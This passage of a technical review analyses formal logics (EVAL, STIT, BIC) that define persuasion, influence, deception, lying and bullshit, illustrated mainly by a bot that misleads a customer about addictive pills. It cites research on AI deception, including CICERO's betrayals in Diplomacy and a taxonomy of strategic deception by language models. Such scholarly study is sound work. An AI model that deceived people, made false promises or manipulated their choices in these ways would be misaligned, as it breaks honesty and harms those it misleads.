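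This works as long as speakers keep to the relation. Conradie and colleagues show how it can fail when two speakers want the listener to reach different conclusions and only one keeps to the relation. The other knows the relation, predicts the first speaker's declaration, and chooses its own so that the two together point to a false state. Under suitable conditions, this strategic speaker always wins. A drug seller could do something similar alone. If customers take "cures all pain" to mean "helps a bit", the seller can claim that a useless pill cures all pain, and they will conclude that it helps a bit.

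A sceptical listener can be just as vulnerable as a trusting one if the speaker knows how the listener discounts claims. Conradie and colleagues also describe how a speaker can present a false relation to the listener over several episodes, like a conjurer who lets the audience think they have spotted the trick.

### Optimists and pessimists

A changed belief changes what John does only if his choices depend on his beliefs. Bonnet and colleagues make the connection with two definitions of a rational choice. Both compare the outcomes that an agent finds plausible for each available option:

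- An *optimistic* agent chooses rationally if the best plausible outcome of its choice is at least as good as the best plausible outcome of any other option.
- A *pessimistic* agent chooses rationally if the worst plausible outcome of its choice is at least as good as the worst plausible outcome of any other option.

Suppose John thinks that taking the pills might turn out well or badly, and that not taking them would be neutral. One plausible good history is enough for an optimistic John to take the pills, and one plausible bad history is enough for a pessimistic John to refuse them. EVAL has no probabilities, so the likelihood of each history doesn't affect his choice.

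If John was sure that he would not take a pill and then takes it, the pessimistic definition counts his choice as rational, whatever the pill does to him. This is because no outcome of taking it was plausible to him, so none of its plausible outcomes was bad. The optimistic definition doesn't have this problem, because it requires a plausible outcome that is good enough.

Writing Ratⱼ for "j's choice is rational" (in either sense), Bonnet and colleagues define a new agency operator and use it to define influence:

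[j rstit]φ = Ratⱼ → [j cstit]φ

Influences(i, j, φ) = Kpostᵢ [i dstit] X [j rstit]φ

Agent i knowingly sees to it that agent j, if rational, will bring about φ. As with persuasion, the result must not have been inevitable.

### Influence and the freedom to refuse

Lorini and Sartor introduced the "if rational" condition to avoid a contradiction. Under the obvious definition, i influences j by seeing to it that j will deliberatively see to it that φ, which is impossible in STIT logic. If i's action guarantees φ at the next moment, φ is true on every history that still passes through that moment. This means j cannot deliberatively see to it that φ, because φ is already inevitable when j acts and no agent can deliberatively see to something inevitable.

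Lorini and Sartor's solution was to let j have other options as long as they are not rational ones. Their example has an apple, a banana and a pear on a table. The second of two people prefers apples to bananas and bananas to pears. When the first person eats the apple, the second can still choose either remaining fruit, but only the banana is a rational choice, so the first has influenced the second to eat the banana. In EVAL's notation, their definition is:

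[i cstit] X (Ratⱼ → [j dstit]φ)

Here [j dstit] ensures that j could have avoided φ. Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin (2022) restate the definition with this requirement in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Seeing-to-it-that*. Lorini and Sartor also define *strong* influence, which adds ¬□X[j rstit]φ, meaning that on some history j would have made a rational choice without bringing about φ.

| Condition | Influence (Lorini and Sartor) | Strong influence (Lorini and Sartor) | Influence (EVAL) |
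|---|---|---|---|
| i's action guarantees that j, if rational, brings about φ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| This was not inevitable | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| j, if rational, could still have avoided φ | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| i knows what its action does | Not required | Not required | Yes |

Ann's case depends on the third row. After she hides the pills, John can only do nothing. An agent with a single option is always rational, so John "rationally" sees to it, in Chellas's weak sense, that he takes no pill. Had Ann left the pills in the closet, he would have taken one. She knows all this, so by EVAL's definition she influences him. By Lorini and Sartor's definition she does not, because he can no longer take a pill. Their definition allows influence by removing options, as the person who eats the apple does, but some alternative must remain. It sounds more natural to say that Ann *stopped*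 John from taking the pills than that she influenced him not to, so Lorini and Sartor's older definition seems closer to ordinary usage here.

Once Ann has removed the pills, John won't take the drug, even if he still believes that it is harmless. Strictly, though, she does persuade him that he cannot take a pill. Agents in EVAL always know what they can do, so John believes that the option is gone. Ann knowingly guaranteed that belief, and he would not have had it if she had left the pills alone. Her act is regimentation because the missing option, rather than the belief, keeps him from taking the drug, but Bonnet and colleagues give no formula that expresses this.

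Persuasion and regimentation also don't cover every kind of influence. In an example from Herzig and colleagues, one person turns on the heating in a room, and another, who wants to save energy, closes the window. Turning on the heating meant that an open window would waste energy, but it didn't remove an option or correct a mistake. Lorini and Sartor put rewards and punishments in this category. EVAL's formula for influence can cover such cases because it doesn't restrict the means.

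### Does persuasion lead to influence?

Bonnet and colleagues connect persuasion to influence in their Proposition 3. According to the proposition, i influences j to do a if two conditions hold. First, i persuades j that doing a may turn out well for j and that no other action will. Second, i knows that j will be optimistically rational and able to do a.

The proposition is false as printed, because its premises allow that j would have done a anyway. A model with one moment and two histories shows this. Agent i makes a suggestion in one history and does nothing in the other. In both, j does a at the next step, which is j's only option. Beforehand, both agents consider both histories possible and plausible.

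| | i makes the suggestion | i does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| What j can do next | Only a | Only a |
| Value of the history for j | Good | Neutral |
| j then believes that a may turn out well and nothing else will | Yes | No |
| j's choice is rational | Yes | Yes |
| j, if rational, sees to it that j does a | Yes | Yes |

The model satisfies all five of EVAL's constraints. Now take the history on which i makes the suggestion, and check the definitions against it:

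- **Persuasion** holds. The suggestion guarantees the belief in the third row, and j would not have had that belief if i had done nothing. Only one history contains the suggestion, so i knows, given its choice, that this is the result.
- **The remaining premises** hold. On both histories j can do a and chooses rationally, so i knows this ex ante.
- **Influence** fails. The last row says "yes" on both histories, so it was inevitable that j, if rational, would do a. [i dstit] excludes whatever is inevitable.

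The mistake in the published proof is to conclude that i deliberatively sees to it that j, if rational, does a, from the premises that i deliberatively sees to it that j has certain beliefs and that a rational agent with those beliefs does a. This inference is valid for [i cstit] but not for [i dstit], because a consequence of something avoidable may itself be unavoidable. For example, if Ann deliberatively sees to it that John sleeps on the sofa tonight, it follows that he sleeps somewhere or stays awake, but she does not deliberatively see to that, since it would be true whatever she did. Lorini and Sartor had pointed out a similar failure for their own influence operator, where influencing someone to make two things true at once does not entail influencing them to make each one true.

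The missing premise is that i knows the choice was still open:

Kpostᵢ ¬□X [j rstit]choose(aⱼ)

That is, there must be some history on which j next makes a rational choice other than a. Lorini and Sartor use the clause after Kpostᵢ to define strong influence.

The proposition's second problem is the premise that i knows that j will be rational. This is ex ante knowledge, and whatever an agent knows ex ante is true on every history through the moment. So after the suggestion, j must be rational on every history that remains. But j now believes that only choice a may turn out well, so any other choice would be irrational. The premises therefore leave j with only one option after being persuaded, which is an odd way to model influence by changing beliefs.

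Fortunately the premise is unnecessary, since influence only concerns what j will do *if* rational. Nor does one need to assume that j can do a. If j finds it plausible that doing a will turn out well, then a occurs in some world that j cannot rule out, and EVAL's agents are never wrong about what they can do. A corrected proposition needs just two premises:

Suppose agent i persuades agent j that action a may turn out well for j and that nothing else will. If i also knows ex post that j's rational choice of a was not already settled (Kpostᵢ ¬□X[j rstit]choose(aⱼ)), then i influences j to choose a, written Influences(i, j, choose(aⱼ)). This holds when rationality is read as optimistic throughout.

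After i's action, a is the only option with a good plausible outcome, so j, who is an optimist, does a if j is rational. The first premise implies that i knows its action guarantees this, and the second implies that i knows it was not inevitable.

The second premise is needed even when the persuadee has a real choice. Suppose John already thinks that taking the pills would be neutral and that going without them would be bad, so he will take them if he is rational. If the bot then persuades him that taking them may turn out well, it changes his opinion of the pills without influencing him to take them. Similarly, an advertiser who persuades people who were already going to buy a product has not influenced them to buy it.

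A persuader must also know which type of agent it is dealing with. If John is a pessimist and believes that the pills may turn out well or badly, he will still refuse them if not taking them is neutral. Bonnet and colleagues say that to influence a pessimist to choose an action a, one has to persuade him that a has no bad outcome and that every alternative has one.

Their treatment of John's own case needs a similar repair. They use the ex ante operator for the premise that the bot knows it makes the suggestion. But an agent that knows ex ante what it will do has no alternative, and so cannot deliberatively see to anything. The premise therefore rules out the conclusion that the bot influences John. The premise that Ann knows she will hide the pills creates the same problem for her part of the example. Both premises become harmless if the knowledge is ex post, but the account must then add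 that the bot could have stayed silent, and that John might in that case have rationally done without the pills.

Even after these repairs, EVAL describes only one route from a changed belief to a changed choice, in which the persuadee comes to see the options differently. Jeong and colleagues found changes in behaviour that did not obviously follow this route. They argued with AI agents about one subject, such as research on geoengineering, and then gave them an unrelated task, such as finding out how a friend could quit smoking. Compared with a baseline, the agents spent 56 percent longer on web research and visited 16 percent more domains. How easily an agent changed its stated position did not reliably predict how much its behaviour changed. An argument about geoengineering gives a rational agent no reason to search differently for advice on smoking, so EVAL's definitions do not predict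 this effect.

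## What separates deceiving from persuading?

Bonnet and colleagues get from persuasion to deception by adding a single clause:

Deceives(i, j, φ) = Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ BᵢX¬φ

Agent i deceives j about φ when i persuades j that φ is true but believes that φ will be false at the next moment, when j comes to believe it. The paper's example is a student who tells a professor that family commitments kept him from studying, although he had none.

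The other conditions for persuasion also apply to deception, so an act that convinces nobody isn't deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), however, doesn't require success. It adapts a definition from psychology to language models, under which deception is a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. The condition on the deceiver's belief is nearly the same as in EVAL.

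The added clause concerns only what the persuader, i, believes. It doesn't require i to say or want anything, and i may be wrong about φ. If i misleads j with a true statement, Bonnet and colleagues class the act as ordinary persuasion.

They also define four related kinds of act:

| Name | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by smooth-talking | Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ ¬KpostᵢX¬φ ∧ ¬Kpostᵢ¬X¬φ | i persuades j that φ, and knows neither that φ will be false nor that it will be true |
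| Malevolent deception | Deceives(i, j, φ) ∧ BᵢX(Bⱼφ → badⱼ) | i deceives j, and believes that if j then believes φ, the history is bad for j |
| Benevolent deception | Deceives(i, j, φ) ∧ BᵢX(Bⱼφ → goodⱼ) | i deceives j, and believes that if j then believes φ, the history is good for j |
| Reckless deception | Deceives(i, j, φ) ∧ ¬KpostᵢX(Bⱼφ → goodⱼ) ∧ ¬KpostᵢX(Bⱼφ → badⱼ) | i deceives j, and knows neither of those two conditionals |

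A journalist who spreads a rumour without any idea whether it is true is a smooth-talker. A charlatan with a miracle cure for baldness is a malevolent deceiver. Bonnet and colleagues' example of reckless deception is a politician who gets people to believe that Brexit will bring money for the health service, without knowing or caring whether Brexit will be good for them.

The definitions of deception, malevolent deception and benevolent deception use ex ante belief, while the clauses for smooth-talking and recklessness use ex post knowledge. Mixing the two gives some odd results, which are easiest to see in a concrete model.

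### The bot and John in six worlds

The model has two agents, the bot and John, and two steps. At the first step, the bot either recommends the pills or says nothing, and John does nothing. If the bot recommended the pills, John can take or decline them at the second step. If the bot said nothing, he has no pills to take. Neither agent acts after the second step.

Let p mean "the pills are addictive". The claim φ that the bot gets John to believe is then ¬p.

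| World | Pills | Bot | John | History for John | Plausible to the bot | Plausible to John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (actual) | Addictive | Recommends | Takes them | Bad | Yes | No |
| A2 | Addictive | Recommends | Declines | Neutral | No | No |
| A3 | Addictive | Says nothing | Has none | Neutral | Yes | Yes |
| H1 | Harmless | Recommends | Takes them | Good | Yes | Yes |
| H2 | Harmless | Recommends | Declines | Neutral | No | Yes |
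| H3 | Harmless | Says nothing | Has none | Neutral | Yes | Yes |

The three A-worlds form one moment and the three H-worlds another. The bot can tell these moments apart, so at A1 it can rule out the H-worlds but not A1, A2 or A3. John cannot rule out any of the six. As in the story, a history is bad for John if he becomes addicted and good if he escapes both addiction and pain. Each agent has the same options in both moments and, at every world, finds at least one world plausible, so the model meets EVAL's five constraints.

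Each part of the definition of malevolent deception is true at A1:

- **The bot guarantees the belief.** When the bot recommends the pills, A3 and H3 drop out. John's remaining plausible worlds are H1 and H2, and the pills are harmless in both, so he believes ¬p. This happens at A1 and at A2.
- **The belief was avoidable.** At A3 the bot says nothing. John is left with A3 and H3, finds both plausible, and has no opinion about the pills.
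- **The bot knows this.** Given that it recommends the pills, the bot cannot rule out A1 or A2. Its act guarantees the belief at both, and the belief was avoidable at both. So the bot persuades John that the pills are harmless.
- **The bot believes the claim is false.** It finds A1 and A3 plausible, and the pills are still addictive at the next moment in both. So the bot deceives John.
- **The bot believes the false belief goes with a bad history.** At A1, John comes to believe ¬p and his history is bad. At A3 he doesn't come to believe ¬p, so the conditional "if John believes ¬p, his history is bad" is automatically true. So the deception is malevolent.

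John also makes the same choice as in the story. After the message, taking the pills has a good plausible outcome and declining has only a neutral one, so an optimistic John takes them.

Bonnet and colleagues reach the same verdict in their Proposition 5, but the proposition is false as printed. One premise is that the bot knows ex ante that it will make the suggestion. As with influence, this leaves the bot no alternative, so it cannot persuade anyone of anything. All the premises hold in a single-world model in which nobody deceives anybody. The timing is also wrong. The claim in the proposition is that John has ingested the drug and is not addicted, but he is supposed to form his new belief right after the message, before he has taken anything. The six-world model avoids both problems because the bot can stay silent and the claim is about the pills themselves.

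In the model, the bot is both a malevolent deceiver and a *reckless* one. It expects John to take the pills, but it can't rule out A2, where he believes the message and declines anyway, so it doesn't know that his history will be bad. Ex post knowledge in EVAL covers only what the agent's own choice guarantees, so this happens whenever the victim can still choose between a bad history and a better one. This means that a swindler can be as sure as anyone ever is that the victim will be ruined and still not count as knowing it.

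The smallest fix is to replace knowledge with belief in the definition of reckless deception. The definition then covers exactly the deceptions that are neither malevolent nor benevolent, but the label "reckless" becomes slightly misleading, because a deceiver who firmly expects a neutral outcome still falls under it.

### Changing one fact at a time

In the next table, John stays the same and the bot varies. Where the bot doesn't know whether the pills are addictive, it cannot rule out any of the six worlds. In every row about the bot, it recommends the pills and persuades John that they are harmless.

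The last row needs its own small model, in which a doctor who knows that an illness is incurable can either tell the patient that it is curable or say nothing. The patient trusts the doctor in the same way that John trusts the bot. Every history in which the illness is incurable is bad for the patient.

| Case | Actual world | Plausible to the persuader | Deceives | Smooth-talks | Malevolent | Benevolent | Reckless |
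|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bot knows the pills are addictive | A1 | A1, A3 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The bot wrongly believes they are harmless | A1 | H1, H3 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| The bot wrongly believes they are addictive | H1 | A1, A3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The bot rightly believes they are addictive, without knowing it | A1 | A1, A3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
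| The bot rightly believes they are harmless, without knowing it | H1 | H1, H3 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| The bot knows they are harmless | H1 | H1, H3 | No | No | No | No | No |
| The bot has no opinion | A1 | A1, A3, H1, H3 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| The bot knows they are addictive, and did not expect to send the message | A1 | A3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The doctor comforts the dying patient | The doctor says "curable" | Both incurable histories | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

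Some rows differ only in the actual world, and their verdicts are identical. For example, a bot that believes the pills are addictive without knowing it gets the same verdicts whether it is right or wrong. This follows from the definitions, because in EVAL a deceiver always knows that it is deceiving:

Deceives(i, j, φ) → Kpostᵢ Deceives(i, j, φ)

This is because i has the same ex post knowledge and the same ex ante beliefs at every world that it cannot rule out and in which it performs the same action as it actually does. The definition consists of one piece of ex post knowledge and one ex ante belief, so it is true at all of these worlds or at none. So nobody can deceive by accident in EVAL, and whether an act is deceptive can't depend on any fact that the deceiver is unsure of.

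### Does the victim have to end up wrong?

Suppose the bot wrongly believes the pills are addictive but recommends them to John, who correctly believes they are harmless. He takes them and his back stops hurting. By EVAL's definitions, the bot has malevolently deceived John into a true belief on a history that is good for him.

Like Sartre's prisoner Ibbieta, the bot says something that it believes is false but that is true. EVAL's clause requires only that the bot believe the statement is false. On the traditional definition of deceiving, the bot tried to deceive John and failed.

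The obvious repair is to add falsity as a separate clause:

Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ BᵢX¬φ ∧ X¬φ

With this change, the lucky bot does not count as deceiving John, but deceivers no longer always know that they are deceiving. A bot that merely believes the pills are addictive would deceive John at A1 but not at H1, although its beliefs and message are the same at both. Replacing Bᵢ with Kpostᵢ in the original clause would also exclude the lucky bot, since whatever an agent knows is true. But it would also exclude a bot that correctly believes the pills are addictive but can't rule out that they are harmless. Sellers could then avoid counting as deceivers by not checking.

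Researchers who define deception for AI systems also disagree about whether the deceived agent's belief must be false. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), an agent S deceives an agent T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about φ, and S does not believe φ. The survey *AI Deception* (2025), by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, requires the receiver's belief to conflict with the sender's but explicitly allows the receiver's belief to be true.

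Leaving falsity out seems defensible for Bonnet and colleagues' purpose. A regulator deciding which messages to forbid has little reason to excuse a seller who tried to get someone addicted but was wrong about the pills. Still, most people would find it strange to say that John was deceived about the pills when everything he believed about them was true.

### Honest advisers and smooth-talkers

A worse problem is that the table's smooth-talking column counts both the bot that rightly believes the pills are harmless and says so, and the bot that makes an honest mistake, as smooth-talkers alongside the journalist with the rumour.

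Bonnet and colleagues say this category is meant to represent complete uncertainty, where the persuader believes neither φ nor its negation. But their formula rules out only *knowledge*, and an agent can believe something without knowing it. This is very common in EVAL because of its limits on what agents can come to know. A doctor who starts out unsure and reads the results of a hundred trials can end up believing that the drug is safe, but she won't know it, so reassuring a patient counts as smooth-talking. A friend who assures John that Ann will forgive him also counts as smooth-talking, as long as Ann can still refuse.

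The formula also fails to separate smooth-talking from deception. A bot that believes but does not know that the pills are addictive does both. Bonnet and colleagues describe smooth-talking as weaker than deceiving, but neither implies the other. For example, a bot that *knows* the pills are addictive deceives John without smooth-talking him.

Using belief in both clauses fixes all of this:

Persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ ¬BᵢXφ ∧ ¬BᵢX¬φ

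Among the bots in the table, only the one with no opinion is now a smooth-talker, and nobody can smooth-talk and deceive about the same claim. The change also brings smooth-talking closer to bullshit as Sakama and colleagues define it, and Bonnet and colleagues say the two are equivalent. The drawback is that EVAL has no degrees of belief, so an adviser who believes φ on weak grounds is now classified the same way as one who has studied the matter for years. The original formula did count careless advisers as smooth-talkers, but it counted nearly everyone else as one too.

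In EVAL, a persuader who has no opinion on whether φ is true never deceives, so Michael, who vouched for the dangerous bridge, did not deceive Gertrude. But the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* requires only that the deceiver *not believe* φ, so under it a persuader with no opinion can deceive.

In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) adopt a version of that definition and draw the boundary between persuasion and deception in the same place: a persuader, unlike a deceiver, operates as though the claim is true. They count an agent as believing a claim if it acts differently depending on whether the claim is true. They argue that wilful ignorance and uncertainty make the boundary hard to draw for people but not for algorithms, because a developer who designs a program to promote a claim without encoding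 it as true has made an explicit choice.

This works well for a simple sales bot that recommends the same pills whatever is in them. The bot has no beliefs about whether the pills are addictive, but a regulator can easily check whether its message depends on the facts. The argument about developers is less convincing for language models, because nobody decides claim by claim what the model will operate on as true.

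EVAL could replace BᵢX¬φ with ¬BᵢXφ, as Starace and colleagues do, but it would then also need a falsity clause. Otherwise a seller who recommends harmless pills with no opinion about them would count as deceiving customers, even though what the customers come to believe is true. With both changes, smooth-talking would cover only the cases where a persuader with no opinion happens to be right.

### Promises that come false by being believed

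The clause BᵢX¬φ describes what i believes before it chooses, so it also covers histories on which i does something else. This matters for claims that the speaker can make true or false. It makes no difference for a fact like the chemistry of a pill, which the bot can't change by talking.

False promises are the most familiar example. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, classifies both false promises and dishonest statements of intention as strategic deception. One of its examples is the premeditated betrayals by CICERO, a system Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy.

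EVAL can represent some false promises. Suppose the bot promises John a refund and is certain that it will never pay. It doesn't know ex ante that it won't pay, because it still *could*. But if it regards every history on which it pays as implausible, it believes that it won't, which is enough to satisfy the clause. If the clause required ex ante knowledge, no promise could count as deceptive while the speaker was still able to keep it.

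The definition fails when the speaker would have acted differently without the promise. Suppose a country in a game like Diplomacy promises its neighbour peace. The neighbour believes this and moves its troops away from the border, and the country then attacks. Without the promise the troops would have stayed, and the country would not have attacked. Let φ be "no attack is coming". Before it speaks, the country finds two histories plausible:

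- It promises peace, the troops leave, and it attacks. On this history φ is false.
- It says nothing, the troops stay, and it doesn't attack. On this history φ is true.

Because φ is true on one of them, the country does not believe ex ante that φ will be false. So by EVAL's definition it has not deceived its neighbour but only smooth-talked it, as if it had no idea whether it was going to attack. This is a bad result, since it is hard to think of a clearer deception in Diplomacy.

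The philosopher Don Fallis allows for something similar in his definitions of lying. As Mahon reports them, a speaker can lie by stating something they believe will be false if they succeed in communicating it, even if it would otherwise have been true.

In EVAL, the smallest repair is to swap two operators:

XBᵢ¬φ instead of BᵢX¬φ

The clause now means that i believes φ is false right *after* acting. Once the country has made its promise, the histories on which it says nothing are ruled out. The only plausible history left is the one with the attack, so the country believes φ is false, and it has deceived its neighbour. The repaired clauses for smooth-talking need the same swap.

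The drawback comes from EVAL's assumption that everyone observes everyone's actions. Suppose a pharmacist honestly assures John that some pills are safe. At the same step, a laboratory across the road hangs out a flag that only the pharmacist can interpret, warning of a contaminated batch. A moment later, she believes the pills are dangerous and John believes they are safe. Under the swapped clause she has deceived him, although she believed her assurance when she gave it. Putting Kpostᵢ in front of the clause would clear her, because the laboratory might not have hung out the flag. But it would also clear the country if its neighbour could have done something at the same step to make the country call off the attack.

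The swap also helps with the row of the table where the bot did not expect to send its message. An agent in EVAL must regard everything it can do as possible, but not necessarily as plausible. This bot finds only A3 plausible, where it says nothing and John forms no belief about the pills. The conditionals "if John believes ¬p, his history is bad" and "if John believes ¬p, his history is good" are both automatically true at A3, because John has no such belief there. So a bot that lies on impulse counts as malevolent, benevolent and reckless. If the operators are also swapped in the clauses about harm and benefit, the unexpected message resets the bot's plausible worlds to A1 and A2. The deception is then only reckless, because John's history is bad at A1 and neutral at A2.

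If agents had to find everything they can do plausible, which may seem a simpler rule, no promise like the country's promise of peace could ever be a deception. The rule would have to hold at later moments too, so after making the promise, the country would still find it plausible that it will keep its word, as long as it can.

### Does deception need a victim or a beneficiary?

In EVAL, harm and benefit only distinguish kinds of deception. Chen and colleagues instead make benefit to the deceiver part of the definition, and they do not require intention. A signal from an AI system is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, acts rationally on it, and thereby gives the sender an actual or potential gain. This clearly covers the pill seller, but not the doctor who comforts a dying patient and gets nothing out of it. But the gain may be indirect and long-term,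 so one could argue that the doctor gains a calmer ward. It is therefore hard to see which deceptions the gain condition would reliably exclude.

Starace and colleagues define deception without reference to harm, which they assess separately. They sort research on deceptive algorithms into four levels of risk, based partly on how severe and reversible the possible harm is and how many people it could affect. They also argue that some deception is useful, such as when a game character misleads players to teach them to recognize manipulation. Under their definition, both this character and a fraudster deceive, but research on the character gets a lower risk level if the game reveals the trick immediately.

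EVAL's labels depend on what the victim likes and dislikes, even though they sound like moral judgements. Mahon mentions the classic justified lie, in which someone misleads a Gestapo officer about where a Jewish person is hiding. If the officer wants to make the arrest and fears being punished for failing, the rescuer expects a history that is bad for the officer, which makes the rescuer a malevolent deceiver in EVAL.

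The doctor's case also shows a logical fault. Mahon's article quotes the remark that some people would call it a white lie to tell the dying what they need to hear to die in peace. Yet EVAL classifies the doctor's case as malevolent, and it is the only case in the table that is malevolent without also being reckless, which makes the doctor a purer example of malevolence than the bot.

The reason is that the arrow in Bⱼφ → badⱼ is a material conditional, which is true whenever its second part is true, even if the first part is unrelated. Every history that the doctor finds plausible is bad for the patient, so the doctor believes "if the patient believes the illness is curable, the history is bad" in the same sense as "if it rains, the history is bad". Nothing in the formula requires the belief to cause the harm. The same fault makes a swindler who cheats a billionaire out of a small sum a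 *benevolent* deceiver if all the billionaire's histories are good anyway.

The smallest repair is to require that the bad outcome was avoidable, by adding Bᵢ♦¬badⱼ to the definition of malevolent deception. The doctor then no longer counts as malevolent, because he or she believes that every open history is bad for the patient. The bot still does, because it knows that John's history is neutral if the bot says nothing. But the doctor counts as malevolent again if some surgeon could still save the patient, even if nobody expects that to happen, because there is then an open history that isn't bad.

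A more robust repair compares what the deceiver expects with and without the false belief. It adds this clause:

BᵢX(¬Bⱼφ → ¬badⱼ)

The deceiver must now also believe that the history won't be bad if the victim does *not* come to believe φ. The doctor doesn't believe this, with or without the surgeon, but the bot does, because John has no pills to take at A3.

This comparison has a well-known weakness in cases that philosophers call preemption. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of Batman, who drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, yet the heart attack surely harmed him. The bot could exploit this weakness if a rival were ready to sell John equally addictive pills, with an honest label, whenever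 the bot stayed silent. John's history would then be bad even without the false belief. The bot would know this, so it would no longer count as malevolent.

Beckers and colleagues solve the problem with causal models, in which equations describe how some variables determine others. To test whether an event caused an outcome, we may hold some other facts fixed as they actually were and ask what would have happened without the event. The rival in the example actually sold John nothing. If we hold this fixed and remove the bot's message, John doesn't become addicted, so the message caused his addiction.

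On this account, an outcome must also fall below a default level of utility to count as harm. This distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman thinks about giving Robin his golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but Batman has not harmed him, because Robin had no reason to expect the clubs. If Robin had been his caddy for years and received a set every season, the default would be different. EVAL's three values already capture part of this distinction. If having no golf clubs is neutral for Robin, Batman can lie to him about having none to spare without being malevolent.

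Defining malevolent deception along these lines would require adding causal equations to EVAL and defending the choice of default. Checking for harm is also intractable in general, although Beckers and colleagues expect the models that arise in practice to be small enough to check every possibility.

Three values are also too few when someone deceives a person to prevent something worse. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him much more severely. They assign a value of 1 to Bob being unhurt, 0.5 to hitting the fence and 0 to hitting the stationary car. If being unhurt is the default, the autonomous car harms Bob but does not *strictly* harm him, since doing nothing would have led to a worse outcome.

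Ann would face a similar choice if John were addicted and about to take an overdose. She tells him, falsely, that the manufacturer has recalled the pills as poisonous, so he stops taking them and goes through a miserable withdrawal. If withdrawal and death are both simply bad, Ann is a malevolent deceiver under EVAL's original definition. With the comparison added, she is not malevolent, but she can't be benevolent either, because the history she expects is still bad.

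*Counterfactual harm* (2022) also uses a default, but the default is an action instead of a level of utility. It compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done the normal or required thing. For deception, the result depends heavily on what a seller owes a customer. The bot's message harms John if the default is silence, because he would then have bought nothing. If the default is an honest warning, a seller who hands over the pills without mentioning addiction also harms him, as long as the warning would have stopped him from taking them.

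## How is deception defined when statements and intentions are represented?

EVAL doesn't record what the bot's message claims or whether the bot wants John to believe it. Lying, unlike deceiving, can't be defined without this information. Sakama and colleagues therefore use a logic called BIC, which has operators for belief, intention and communication. BIC has no actions, preferences or time, so it is much simpler than EVAL, and each of its formulas describes a single moment.

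### Three operators and six connections

Let i be the speaker, j the hearer and σ any sentence.

- Bᵢσ means that i believes σ.
- Iᵢσ means that i intends σ to be true.
- Cᵢⱼσ means that i communicates σ to j, in words or by other means.

Each operator has its own arrows between worlds and the same kind of truth condition as belief. Belief obeys KD45. Intention and communication obey only K and D, so nobody intends or communicates a contradiction. Six more axioms connect the operators:

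| | When it is so | When it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and belief | Iᵢσ → BᵢIᵢσ | ¬Iᵢσ → Bᵢ¬Iᵢσ |
| Communication and belief | Cᵢⱼσ → BᵢCᵢⱼσ | ¬Cᵢⱼσ → Bᵢ¬Cᵢⱼσ |
| Communication and intention | Cᵢⱼσ → IᵢCᵢⱼσ | ¬Cᵢⱼσ → Iᵢ¬Cᵢⱼσ |

Agents in this system are aware of what they intend and communicate, and they communicate only intentionally. Each axiom matches a condition on the arrows, and Sakama and colleagues conclude from this that the system is sound and complete.

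The last two rows are stronger than they look. Suppose that i does not communicate σ. Then i believes that it doesn't, and by D it can't also believe that it does. Together with the middle column, this gives

Cᵢⱼσ ↔ BᵢCᵢⱼσ

and the same argument gives Cᵢⱼσ ↔ IᵢCᵢⱼσ. Speakers are therefore never wrong about what they have communicated, and they never fail to communicate what they intend to. Yet Sakama and colleagues also require that the hearer receive the statement. BIC therefore can't describe someone whose email bounces without their noticing. The bottom right axiom also makes every omission intentional, so anyone who isn't currently telling their dentist the population of Peru intends not to.

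Because K applies to communication, anyone who communicates a sentence also communicates everything that follows from it. D prevents a speaker from telling the same hearer both σ and ¬σ, even at different times, because BIC does not represent time. BIC therefore cannot represent liars who contradict themselves.

Apart from the axioms about communication, nothing in this logic distinguishes intending from wishing. An agent can intend something while believing that it isn't true, which is reasonable for someone who wants to change things. But no axiom requires the agent to act on the intention, or even to think it achievable.

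### Sincerity, lies and bullshit

Sakama and colleagues build their definitions from these operators:

| Name | Definition |
|---|---|
| Sincere communication | Cᵢⱼσ ∧ Bᵢσ |
| Intentional sincere communication | Cᵢⱼσ ∧ Bᵢσ ∧ IᵢBⱼσ |
| Lie | Cᵢⱼσ ∧ Bᵢ¬σ ∧ IᵢBⱼσ |
| Lie about truthfulness | Cᵢⱼσ ∧ Bᵢ¬σ ∧ IᵢBⱼBᵢσ |
| Bullshit | Cᵢⱼσ ∧ ¬Bᵢσ ∧ ¬Bᵢ¬σ |
| Intentional bullshit | Cᵢⱼσ ∧ ¬Bᵢσ ∧ ¬Bᵢ¬σ ∧ IᵢBⱼσ |

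They also define withholding information and telling half-truths, which work through silence and through true statements.

The formula for a lie is Mahon's traditional definition in symbols, so Ibbieta still counts as a liar. Philosophers have proposed many alternatives, and Sakama's *Logical Definitions of Lying* (2011) translates twelve of them into a logic of belief and intention. BIC's two kinds of lie come from the two definitions Mahon considers best.

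Mahon uses an example to show why he wants the second definition. An FBI agent is undercover in a criminal organization and doesn't suspect that the boss has found out. The boss tells the agent that there are no informants in the organization. The boss can't intend the agent to believe this, since the agent is an informant and knows it. He can only intend the agent to believe that the boss believes it. The boss therefore doesn't meet the first definition, but he does lie about truthfulness.

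The word "can't" in this example has no counterpart in BIC. The axioms allow the boss to intend that the agent believe there are no informants even when he is certain that the agent believes the opposite, so a modeller has to exclude that intention explicitly.

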